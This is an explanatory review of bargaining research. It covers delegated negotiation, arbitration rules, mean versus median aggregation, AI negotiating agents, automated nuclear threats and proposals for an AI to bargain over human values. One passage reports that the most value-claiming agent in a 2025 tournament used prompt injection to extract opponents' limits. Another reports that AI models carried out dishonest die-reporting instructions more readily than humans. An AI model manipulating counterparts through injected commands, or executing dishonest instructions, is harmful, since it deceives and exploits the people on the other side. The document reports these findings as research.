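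The rival managers cut production much less than predicted. In the version where the same firms faced each other throughout, the aggressive manager's owner earned an average of only 293 points and the other owner 272. Owners chose the aggressive contract in only 16–27% of cases, depending on the version, and they were right to avoid it given how the managers behaved. Huck and colleagues think the rival managers gave up some of their own pay to stop the aggressive firm from getting ahead. Schelling's buyer faces the same danger if the seller refuses out of anger.

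An agent who tries to follow instructions may still misread them. In the 2022 ultimatum experiment, some proposers told an agent what they wanted to offer, and others set only a maximum or a minimum. The agents, who had no stake in the result, treated a limit much like a stated wish, so a high maximum raised the offer even though the agent was free to offer less. If the buyer of the house tells his agent "anything up to $18,000", he may pay more than if he had said he hoped for $16,500.

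### What happens when the agent's own side is watching?

An agent who must answer to the people he represents has a reason to look tough, even when toughness doesn't help them. *Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency* (2009) presents a theoretical model in which a group elects its negotiator. It suggests that the relationship between the group and its negotiator can cause more waste than the information the two bargainers hide from each other.

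Peter Carnevale and colleagues found in 1981 that negotiators who had to justify themselves to constituents reached less valuable joint agreements when they bargained face to face. A barrier between the negotiators removed this effect, apparently because they could no longer try to dominate each other by staring. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found in *Accountability to Constituents* (1984) that accountability lowered joint gains when negotiators did not expect to work together again, but raised them when they did. A representative who expects a long relationship has more reason to avoid a fight and can please his own side by getting a good deal.

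Hardline constituents can have influence out of proportion to their numbers. In experiments reported in *When Constituencies Speak in Multiple Tongues* (2009), Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues gave representatives messages from constituents who wanted either a hard line or cooperation. Representatives tended to compete even when the hardliners were a minority. A hardliner may therefore succeed within her own group but leave it worse off, because her representative becomes more likely to reach an impasse with the other side.

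### Why do people concede less when an arbitrator will decide?

If talks fail, some disputes go to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and imposes a settlement. Governments often require this for police officers and firefighters, whose strikes would be dangerous.

Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed to the sale and will let an arbitrator set the price if they cannot. If they expect the arbitrator to pick the midpoint of their last offers, each side loses money by conceding. With the buyer at $16,000 and the seller at $19,000, the price would be $17,500. If the buyer raises his offer to $17,000 and the seller doesn't move, the buyer will pay $18,000. Each therefore has a reason to stop conceding and wait for the arbitrator. Researchers call this the chilling effect.

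Real arbitrators are harder to manipulate. Henry Farber and Max Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical wage disputes. They found that arbitrators form their own view of a suitable award from the facts of the case and combine it with the two offers:

award = *w* × midpoint of the offers + (1 − *w*) × award that the facts support

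Arbitrators gave the offers less weight (a smaller *w*) when the offers were further apart. A large gap suggests that at least one side is being unreasonable, so the arbitrator can learn little from its offer about what would be fair.

The table applies this formula to the house, with invented weights. The seller asks for $18,000, and the arbitrator thinks the facts support $17,500.

| Buyer's offer | Price if the arbitrator splits the difference | Weight on the midpoint | Price if he discounts extreme offers |
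|---|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | $17,500 | 60% | $17,500 |
| $16,000 | $17,000 | 50% | $17,250 |
| $14,000 | $16,000 | 20% | $17,200 |
| $12,000 | $15,000 | 5% | $17,375 |

When an arbitrator splits the difference, each extra dollar a side demands moves the award 50 cents in its favor. With these weights, if the arbitrator discounts extreme offers, a buyer who lowers his offer from $16,000 to $14,000 saves only $50, and he pays more if he drops to $12,000. How extreme a demand can be before it backfires depends on how quickly the arbitrator gives it less weight. Farber and Bazerman's cases were hypothetical, so the arbitrators did not have to worry about whether either side would hire them again.

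### Does making the arbitrator choose one offer help?

In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed a stricter rule, now called final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must pick the offer he thinks is more suitable. He cannot split the difference, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. Major League Baseball uses this rule for salary disputes.

Final offers can still be far apart. Suppose the buyer and seller know only that the arbitrator's idea of a fair price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $16,500 and $18,500. If the buyer offers $16,500 and the seller asks for $18,500, each wins half the time, and the average price is $17,500. If the seller asks for $18,000 instead, she wins 62.5% of the time, but the average falls by about $60. If she asks for $19,000, she wins only 37.5% of the time, and the average falls by the same amount. Parties who care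 only about the average price therefore do best by staying $2,000 apart. Final-offer arbitration limits exaggeration but still allows a lot of it when the arbitrator is hard to predict.

Parties who dislike risk should make more moderate offers, which win more often but gain less each time. In *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom (1984) studied New Jersey police pay disputes. Unions won about two thirds of the final-offer cases, apparently because they made more cautious offers than employers did, not because arbitrators favoured them. A high success rate can therefore reflect modest demands, as it can with threats between governments.

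In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) compared the systems in a laboratory. They drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from the same distribution under each system. Pairs of bargainers failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. Pairs disagreed much less often when there was no arbitrator and an impasse left them with nothing. They also disagreed less often when the conventional arbitrator's awards varied more, presumably because settling spared them the risk of a bad ruling.

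This is weaker evidence against Stevens's proposal than it seems. The conventional arbitrator's award was drawn from the distribution regardless of the parties' offers, so nobody could gain by holding back in the hope that he would split the difference. The experiment therefore removed the problem that final-offer arbitration is meant to solve. It does strongly support the simpler idea that people hold out more when they have less to lose by it. An arbitrator makes an impasse less frightening, which can be enough to keep two sides from agreeing.

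### Why does exaggeration pay under a mean but not a median?

Some groups use a formula to combine everyone's stated wishes instead of bargaining. Suppose the three siblings who own the house agree to give part of the proceeds to charity, up to $1,000. Anna wants to give $200, Ben $600 and Clara $700. They can use the mean, which is the sum of the three figures divided by three, or the median, which is the middle figure.

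| What they report (Anna, Ben, Clara) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest ($200, $600, $700) | $500 | $600 |
| Clara exaggerates ($200, $600, $1,000) | $600 | $600 |
| Anna exaggerates ($0, $600, $700) | $433 | $600 |
| Both exaggerate ($0, $600, $1,000) | $533 | $600 |

If the donation is the mean of the three reports, Clara can raise it by $100 by claiming to want $1,000, and Anna can lower it by claiming to want nothing. If both do so, even Ben, whose views are moderate, has a reason to lie, because reporting $800 brings the mean up to the $600 he wants. All three are then misreporting, and none can do better by changing their report.

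Under the median, Clara gains nothing by exaggerating, because any figure above $600 gives the same result. She can change the result only by reporting less than $600, which would lower a donation she already thinks is too small. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that no one can gain by misreporting under the median or a family of related rules, as long as each person has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it.

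In a 1907 letter to *Nature*, Francis Galton recommended that juries and committees use the median rather than the mean, which he said would give cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

The median does not reflect how strongly people feel, so if a large donation would leave Anna unable to pay her rent, she cannot show this by reporting a lower figure. It also offers no protection when there are only two people, such as the buyer and seller, because the usual median of two figures is halfway between them, which is the same result as an arbitrator splitting the difference.

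*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on dividing a public budget. People exaggerated more when the group took the mean of their votes than when it used a version of the median.

Olympic judging provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Eric Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges gave their compatriots higher scores than other judges did. They adjusted this bias to the stakes and to how closely they were watched. In ski jumping, the other judges partly offset the bias by giving those athletes lower scores, much as Ben adjusts his report to cancel Anna's and Clara's exaggerations.

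Ski jumping and figure skating dropped extreme scores before averaging the rest, which moves the result from a mean towards a median. Zitzewitz concluded that they dropped too many, especially in skating, and that this may have encouraged judges to trade votes, because a judge whose lone high score will be dropped needs others to give high scores too. He also found that biased judges were less likely to be picked for the Olympics in ski jumping, where a central body chose the judges. They were more likely to be picked in figure skating, where national federations chose them, which suggests that people who choose their own representative may prefer one who will exaggerate for them.

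### Do people become tougher when they instruct a machine?

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (2018) that people made fairer offers when they programmed an agent to bargain for them than when they dealt with the other side directly, although not having to face the other side could have made it easier to take a hard line. Using an agent made people more principled rather than softer, since they were also less likely to accept unfair offers and, in a negotiation, less likely to reach a deal with an unfair opponent.

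The researchers think people rely more on social norms when they have to set out their decisions in advance. In another of their experiments, people who planned their responses also became fairer, even without an agent.

*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) found that groups cooperated more when their members delegated decisions to a program. Members could pay into a common fund, and if the group paid in too little, they risked losing what they had kept. Before play began, some participants chose one of five programs to make all their contributions. One never gave anything, two gave a fixed amount every round, and two adjusted to what the others gave. The programs were labelled only with letters, so that no flattering name could influence the choice.

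In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), Mell, Lucas and colleagues questioned the idea that people who negotiate through agents are simply fairer, since experience may undo this fairness. In three studies, people's willingness to endorse deceptive tactics depended on their past negotiations. Bargaining with a program designed to give them a bad experience could make them more willing. People who had met many hard-bargaining agents might therefore start to ask for similar agents of their own.

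People's honesty when they delegate to a machine also depends on how they instruct it. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, asked participants to report die rolls that determined their pay. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Among those who let a machine report and told it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, 12–16% were honest. People who had to give the machine explicit rules cheated far less than those who set a goal, probably because writing "report a six when I roll a two" makes the lie hard to overlook.

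When Köbis and colleagues let people write instructions in ordinary language, people did not consistently ask AI models to cheat more often than they asked human agents to. But the models were much more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The die-rolling task involved no bargaining, so it does not show how much people would exaggerate their claims in a negotiation. But it suggests why the findings on fairness and dishonesty can both be true. Someone who must specify which offers to accept may think about what is fair, while someone who tells an AI to "get me as much as you can" does not have to think about how the AI will do it.

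### Do dominant AI negotiators win more?

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament to find out which instructions work for AI negotiating agents. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the prompts, then had the agents negotiate with each other about 120,000 times. One exercise was a distributive negotiation over a chair. The other two, over a tenancy and a job offer, were integrative and covered several issues. Agents could walk away without a deal.

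Another AI model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). It scored the two separately, so an agent could be both warm and dominant.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Higher | No significant difference |
| Own gains in completed deals | Lower | Higher |
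| Joint value in completed multi-issue deals | No significant difference | Lower |
| Own gains in multi-issue negotiations, counting failures | Higher | No significant difference |

When failed negotiations were counted, warm agents did better in the multi-issue negotiations because they reached so many more deals. Comparing only completed deals would have made dominance look best and warmth look like a mistake. Leaving out impasses distorts research on human negotiators in the same way. Dominance was not associated with more impasses here, unlike the extreme opening offers in Petrowsky and colleagues' analysis, but it did not significantly raise overall gains either.

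The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which has no human equivalent. It hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal what they were willing to offer, then answered proposals worse than that by asking, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. The overall winner carefully worked out its priorities, its limit and the other side's likely aims before it spoke. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its rivals, and its opponents were among the most satisfied.

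Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones far outperform, and had no memory of past dealings with their opponents. A stronger model might be less swayed by warmth, or harder to trick into revealing its limit.

### What happened when Anthropic's employees asked for tough agents?

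Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to ordinary life because the goods were real. In December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. One asked his agent to be nice because the other traders were his colleagues. Another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The agents then traded on their own for a week. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

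Instructing the AI agents to negotiate aggressively made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold, what buyers paid, or what sellers received after Anthropic adjusted for their asking prices. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy.

The choice of model mattered more. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, or a smaller one, Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference, and 11 of the 28 who had a different model in each version preferred their results with Haiku.

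These results are only weak evidence that toughness is useless. Employees chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have owned or wanted different things from the rest. The estimates are also imprecise. Anthropic found that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but its figures are also compatible with a saving of about $3 per item, as large as the advantage of having the better model.

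Anthropic's comparison of the sellers also has a problem. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, and this gap mostly disappeared after Anthropic accounted for their asking prices, which were $26 higher on average. But a high asking price is part of a hard line. The adjustment was right if aggressive sellers simply had better goods, but if they asked for more than their goods were worth, it removed one of the main ways toughness could have raised the sale price. The result fits the view that an ambitious first offer affects the price more than a tough manner does, though it cannot confirm it.

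Anthropic notes that its finding is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people prompted their agents did affect the results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on bargaining between firms in a supply chain, separates the effects of the model's capability, its developer and the prompt. It cautions against treating the share an AI wins as a fixed trait of the model, since the share also reflects the instructions given to all the agents.

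### Is a threat more believable if a machine will carry it out?

A seller who doubts that a buyer will walk away might believe the threat if a program will close the negotiation automatically at noon on Friday. The program works like one of Schelling's commitments because it removes the buyer's chance to back down at the deadline. The same reasoning applies to nuclear threats.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Dead Hand. When switched on, it monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them and could not reach the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

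Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, surveyed British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public to test how people would respond to a more fully automated threat. In the imaginary scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help. Some respondents read a vague warning, some an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and some an explicit threat that an automated system would carry out.

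Both kinds of explicit threat were more believable than vague ones and made respondents more willing to give in. All three surveys also provided at least some evidence that automation made the threat even more credible or effective, but this added effect was less consistent.

Compared with the vague warning, automated threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and become less willing to disarm. The public also thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident than one under human control, but members of parliament did not. Fear of an accident could add to the pressure to yield, as it does in brinkmanship, but it could also discourage a government from building such a system.

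A survey leaves out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing an opponent that the machine exists and that nobody can switch it off. Respondents only had to accept what they read, but a real government would have to prove both points without showing its enemies how to disable the system. The Soviet Union did not even announce Dead Hand during the Cold War. An opponent that suspects a leader can still switch the machine off has the same reason to doubt the threat as it would without the machine.

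## What does the record predict for people whose values an AI will bargain over?

Having an AI bargain over people's values is still mostly a proposal, so any forecast of how people would respond has to rely on evidence from human bargaining. Some of that evidence applies better than the rest, depending on how the AI would bargain.

### How would an AI bargain over people's values?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then act where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would not help him.

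Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, consistent wish among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, self-contradictory one among 60%. A wish would also count for more if people had a settled philosophy behind it, and it would take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In the same essay, he had second thoughts about fixing these rules in advance, because it is hard to get rid of compromise if people have to compromise on how to do it.

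He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the AI's starting rules. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who feared making a mistake, and asked what they would advise an atheist building the same machine. They would tell the atheist to include the whole world's wishes, not only his own, and the atheist would tell them the same. The al-Qaeda programmers could accept this because they would expect everyone to embrace Islam after enough reflection.

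Bargaining plays a larger part in a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. It uses the "parliamentary model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. That person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked out how such a parliament might decide. The delegates make deals and then vote, believing that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates believe in the lottery, even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to small groups.

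In Arbital's version, the delegates represent people's extrapolated values. A minority of vegans could use much of its limited influence to protect animals, and would probably succeed because few other people would care strongly about being able to hurt them.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) replaced the parliament with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula that picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome. They tentatively concluded that it was inferior to at least one version of its main rival, which averages the theories' verdicts, weighting each by how likely the theory is to be true.

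*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes Jane, who wants to donate her savings but is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that opposes them. If she splits the money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the gifts cancel out. Imaginary representatives of the two theories would do better to bargain and agree on mosquito nets, which both consider worthwhile.

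Yudkowsky and Arbital deal with the wishes of many people, while the other authors write about theories inside one person's head. People, unlike theories, can lie about what they value or become more extreme to gain leverage. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that most voting systems reward people for misrepresenting their preferences, but suggest assuming the problem away, since their delegates are imaginary.

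### Do these schemes reward fanatics?

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg argues that the parliamentary version of CEV would reward cruel wishes. He imagines a few people who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as heretics. The delegates bargain as if a lottery among their votes will decide the outcome, so even a few votes for the worst possible punishment seem to carry some chance of bringing it about. The other delegates would accept a lesser punishment to remove that chance. Someone willing to trade his wish to punish others for resources would also gain, and the crueller his wish, the more he could get.

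Yudkowsky agreed in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If all the others would choose heaven, the lottery is worth this much to them:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would be slightly better off with nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for sparing them.

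Commenters on Cederborg's post doubted that this would matter in practice. One argued that true fanatics are rare and that people who call for eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Yudkowsky argued similarly in his essay that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, Fred's extrapolated wishes would not include killing Steve. Cederborg replied that whatever group the AI served, the members most determined to hurt others would still get the most influence.

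Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty usually use "fanaticism" for a different worry, that a theory a person hardly believes will dictate her choices because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord say their parliament avoids this because a theory's number of delegates depends only on how likely she thinks it is, and a theory cannot gain more influence overall by treating more decisions as vital. Kaczmarek and colleagues say their approach dissolves the problem, while *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* claims only, in its abstract, that bargaining seems somewhat less prone to it.

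Cederborg's objection still stands despite these arguments, because a small delegation can win large concessions if the others dread what it would do if it won the lottery. Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that delegates would keep compromising until the lottery contained nothing they strongly wanted to avoid, but Cederborg fears this same incentive.

His fanatics are sincere and already hold their views. But a rule that rewards them also gives other people a reason to imitate them or become like them.

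### What could a person gain by hardening?

Suppose Anna and Ben inherit a field and ask an AI to divide it. Anna wants woodland and Ben wants pasture. If there is no deal, the field stays bare and is worth nothing to either of them. The Nash bargaining solution maximises:

Anna's share × Ben's share

Each therefore gets half. Now suppose Anna comes to believe that a wood is worthless unless it covers more than 70% of the field. The AI maximises:

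(Anna's share − 0.7) × Ben's share

This gives Anna 0.85 of the field and Ben 0.15. If Ben comes to feel the same way about pasture, no division can satisfy both.

| | Ben stays moderate | Ben hardens |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays moderate** | 0.5 each | Anna 0.15, Ben 0.85 |
| **Anna hardens** | Anna 0.85, Ben 0.15 | No deal |

If *q* is the chance that the other person hardens, the average shares are:

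hardening: 0.85 × (1 − *q*)

staying moderate: 0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.15 × *q*

Hardening and staying moderate give the same expected share when *q* is 0.7, so in one possible equilibrium each side hardens 70% of the time. Both harden in 49% of cases and get nothing. Each side's average share is 0.255, about half of what it would get if both stayed moderate. This is only an illustration, because the threshold is invented and people do not choose their convictions at random.

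In the example, Anna would gain by exaggerating that a small wood is worth nothing to her, which amounts to claiming a tougher reservation point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party with little to gain from agreement bargains from a stronger position. Saying she cares ten times as much about every tree would not help her, because multiplying all her gains by ten does not affect which division gives the largest product.

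Bluffing and real conversion also have different results. If Anna is bluffing, she gets 0.85 of the field and values all of it. If she has really changed her mind, she gets the same 0.85 but values only the 0.15 above her threshold, though she has gained a lot by the standards she used to hold.

A single hardliner has an even larger effect in a bigger group. If 100 people share the field and one of them hardens in the same way, her share rises from 1% to 70.3%, and everyone else's falls to 0.3%. The formula has to make every person better off than no deal, so each of them in effect has a veto. A rule that let the others go ahead without a holdout, as majority voting does, would not reward her this way. Two hardliners are enough to prevent a deal. If each person hardens 70% of the time, which is still an equilibrium at any group size, a group of three fails to reach a deal 78% of the time,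 and a group of ten almost always fails.

### How would this differ from bargaining between people?

A human negotiator has to guess whether someone is bluffing from their manner and past behaviour. Yudkowsky imagined that an AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain, or at least an approximate model of her mind. Such an AI could tell that Anna was pretending. If it ignored bluffs but respected sincere convictions, people could gain only by actually changing their values. An AI that knew people mainly through what they wrote and did would be easier to fool.

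Nobody could walk away from a decision that reshaped the whole world the way a buyer can walk away from a house. People would have to object earlier, while governments and companies were deciding whether to build the AI, and some would have far more power to do so than others. A reader commenting on the Arbital page points out that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, which makes it a doubtful way to prevent conflict. A commenter on Cederborg's post adds that states with strong armies would compare any deal with what they could take by force. Great powers could therefore risk holding out, which most individuals could not.

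It is also unclear what would happen if the bargaining failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible disagreement points, the outcomes that apply when moral theories reach no deal, including a lottery, doing nothing, and the worst available result for each theory. For people, the choice of disagreement point would determine who could refuse a deal without losing much. The experiments on arbitration also found that people hold out more when they have less to fear from failing to agree. If people trusted the AI to prevent a catastrophe whether or not they agreed, they might be less willing to compromise than a union facing a long strike.

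The number of parties matters too. Most of the human evidence comes from pairs, small groups and at most a few dozen governments. If an AI averaged the wishes of billions of people, one person would have little reason to exaggerate, because it would change almost nothing. The leader of a movement with 50 million members would have much more reason to. Positions might therefore harden first in organisations and then among their members, unless every individual had a veto.

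Anger and high opening demands might not affect the AI's calculation if it worked directly from people's values. But the results for warm and dominant agents suggest that current AI agents do respond to an opponent's manner. Even if the AI stayed calm, people could take offence at its proposals or raise their own demands after reading about someone else's, which would affect what they told the AI and whether they accepted its answer.

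Finally, the bargain might be struck only once. Negotiators who expect to meet again have reason to avoid a fight, and they would lose that reason if a single agreement settled the long-term future. Yudkowsky intended his scheme as a starting point that humanity could rewrite, which would make the first result less final. But people might know about the bargain years in advance, which would give movements time to organise around their demands.

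### Will people overstate their values?

Many people will probably exaggerate their values if the AI relies on what they say and gives more to those who make extreme claims. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment on dividing a budget, people exaggerated more under a rule that rewarded it, and Olympic judges have exaggerated even with their reputations at stake. An AI might also make exaggeration easier. People who told a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy when reporting die rolls were much less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves.

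Not everyone will exaggerate, since most people who reported their own die rolls were honest. Some would also see no need to lie because they would expect reflection to prove them right, as Yudkowsky's imaginary programmers do.

This is the safest of the five predictions, but it depends on the rule the AI uses to combine people's answers. Confidence should be high if the AI averages people's stated wishes, lower if it uses something like a median, and low if people believe it can read their minds. Researchers could test the prediction by randomly splitting people into two groups and asking both about their values, telling one group that the answers are only for research and the other that an AI will use them to divide real money. The prediction would be wrong if the second group's answers were no more extreme than the first's, even though its members understood that extreme answers would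 get them more money.

### Will they come to hold the values they profess?

A person cannot decide to believe that a small wood is worthless just to gain leverage. But pretending to feel something sometimes makes people feel it, and some negotiators who acted angry to earn a bonus became angry. Political campaigns may have more lasting effects. Iran's government may have made nuclear energy sacred to some of its citizens by defending it as a national right. Goddard argues that leaders can also become trapped by claims they have repeated for years.

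Conversion would probably happen mostly within movements. A group might teach its members, and above all its children, that compromise on its main demand is shameful. Everyone involved could be sincere, so an AI that looked for liars would not find any. It might still discount the new conviction if it worked out that people would drop it on reflection, as with Fred's hatred. But people who had built their lives around a belief might not drop it.

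The evidence is thin because none of these studies followed people who knew that sincerity would get them a better deal. It supports moderate confidence that movements will harden their members' real values over many years, but low confidence that many individuals will deliberately change their own. Researchers could track what members of such movements privately give up for the cause, such as time or money. If public demands became more extreme over a decade while private sacrifices stayed the same, members would be posturing rather than changing their values.

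### Will intransigence on one issue spread more than general fanaticism?

Seeming fanatical will probably still hurt people when an AI bargains over their values, although one reason it does so in human conflicts may not apply. McManus argues that leaders who seem fanatical about everything do badly because nobody trusts them to stop after a concession. An AI that enforced the bargain would remove this problem, since a fanatic could not make further demands.

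In Arbital's parliament, a person who cares intensely about one question can use most of her influence on it and give way on the rest, while someone who cares equally about everything has to spread hers thinly. Yudkowsky's original rules would also make it easier to block a single thing than to impose a whole way of life. Arbital also describes a fallback, for use if most of humanity turns out to be selfish, that would discard any part of a person's extrapolated values that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had the power to. The fallback could keep a campaigner's refusal to compromise about whales but would discard someone's wish to rule the world.

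If Cederborg is right about the lottery, however, people who wanted to hurt nearly everyone would gain the most. Claims to be inflexible may also spread easily where people lose nothing by making them. In one survey, for example, Americans refused to switch sides on most questions for any amount of money.

Confidence in this prediction should therefore be moderate if being stubborn on one issue reduces a person's influence on others, and low if it doesn't. The prediction would be wrong if people who learned how the AI bargained became unyielding on many unrelated issues as often as on one. It would also be wrong if movements with sweeping demands grew faster than those with a single cause.

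### Will offers of compensation offend people?

Most bargaining relies on compensation. If an AI could not give Anna her wood, it might offer her a larger share of something else. Jane's imaginary representatives settle for mosquito nets without feeling insulted, but real people who hold a value sacred often become angrier when someone offers them money to give it up. An AI that offered people material benefits to abandon a religious duty would probably provoke the same reaction.

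This reaction might be weaker because the AI is an outsider. Blount found that people accept unfair offers more readily from a neutral third party, and an AI might seem equally neutral. But an offer might also seem worse coming from an AI, if people thought a machine had no right to put a price on their faith. In some schemes the AI would bargain with its own model of each person, so nobody would hear an offer until the deal was done. People could then be outraged to learn what the AI had traded away on their behalf.

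We can be fairly confident that material offers will offend people with sacred values, but much less confident that the offense will stop them from accepting a deal. The surveys measured anger at hypothetical offers, and one network of researchers conducted most of the research. In a better test, an AI would propose a settlement to a real local dispute, such as one over the use of a burial ground, and randomly add money, a symbolic concession or nothing. The prediction that material offers cause offense would be wrong if people who held the site sacred were no angrier about the version with money than about the others.

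### Will moderates harden in reply?

In the field example, if Ben copies Anna's threshold of 0.7, he gets nothing instead of 0.15 of the field. But if he hardens a little, and comes to value only what exceeds 0.2, the AI gives him 0.25. His share keeps growing until his threshold reaches 0.3, when no deal is possible. If he misjudges Anna's threshold, he may pass that point by accident.

Under an averaging rule, moderates have a clearer reason to respond, because they can cancel out other people's exaggerations. Ben did this in the charitable donation example, and ski-jumping judges did it in practice.

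People may also take harder positions because they feel threatened or cheated. Voters on both sides in Northern Ireland moved to harder-line parties after the 1998 agreement, and states that lost one crisis usually tried more coercion in the next. Laboratory negotiators, by contrast, often concede more to a tough opponent. But they usually bargain once with a stranger over a small sum, while people whose values an AI bargains over would have years to organise and much more to lose.

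The record justifies moderate confidence that moderates will harden their positions somewhat, but low confidence that they will harden them enough to prevent a deal. An experiment could test the first prediction by showing people either honest or inflated claims from others before they tell an AI what they want. The prediction would be wrong if people who saw inflated claims asked for no more than people who saw honest ones.
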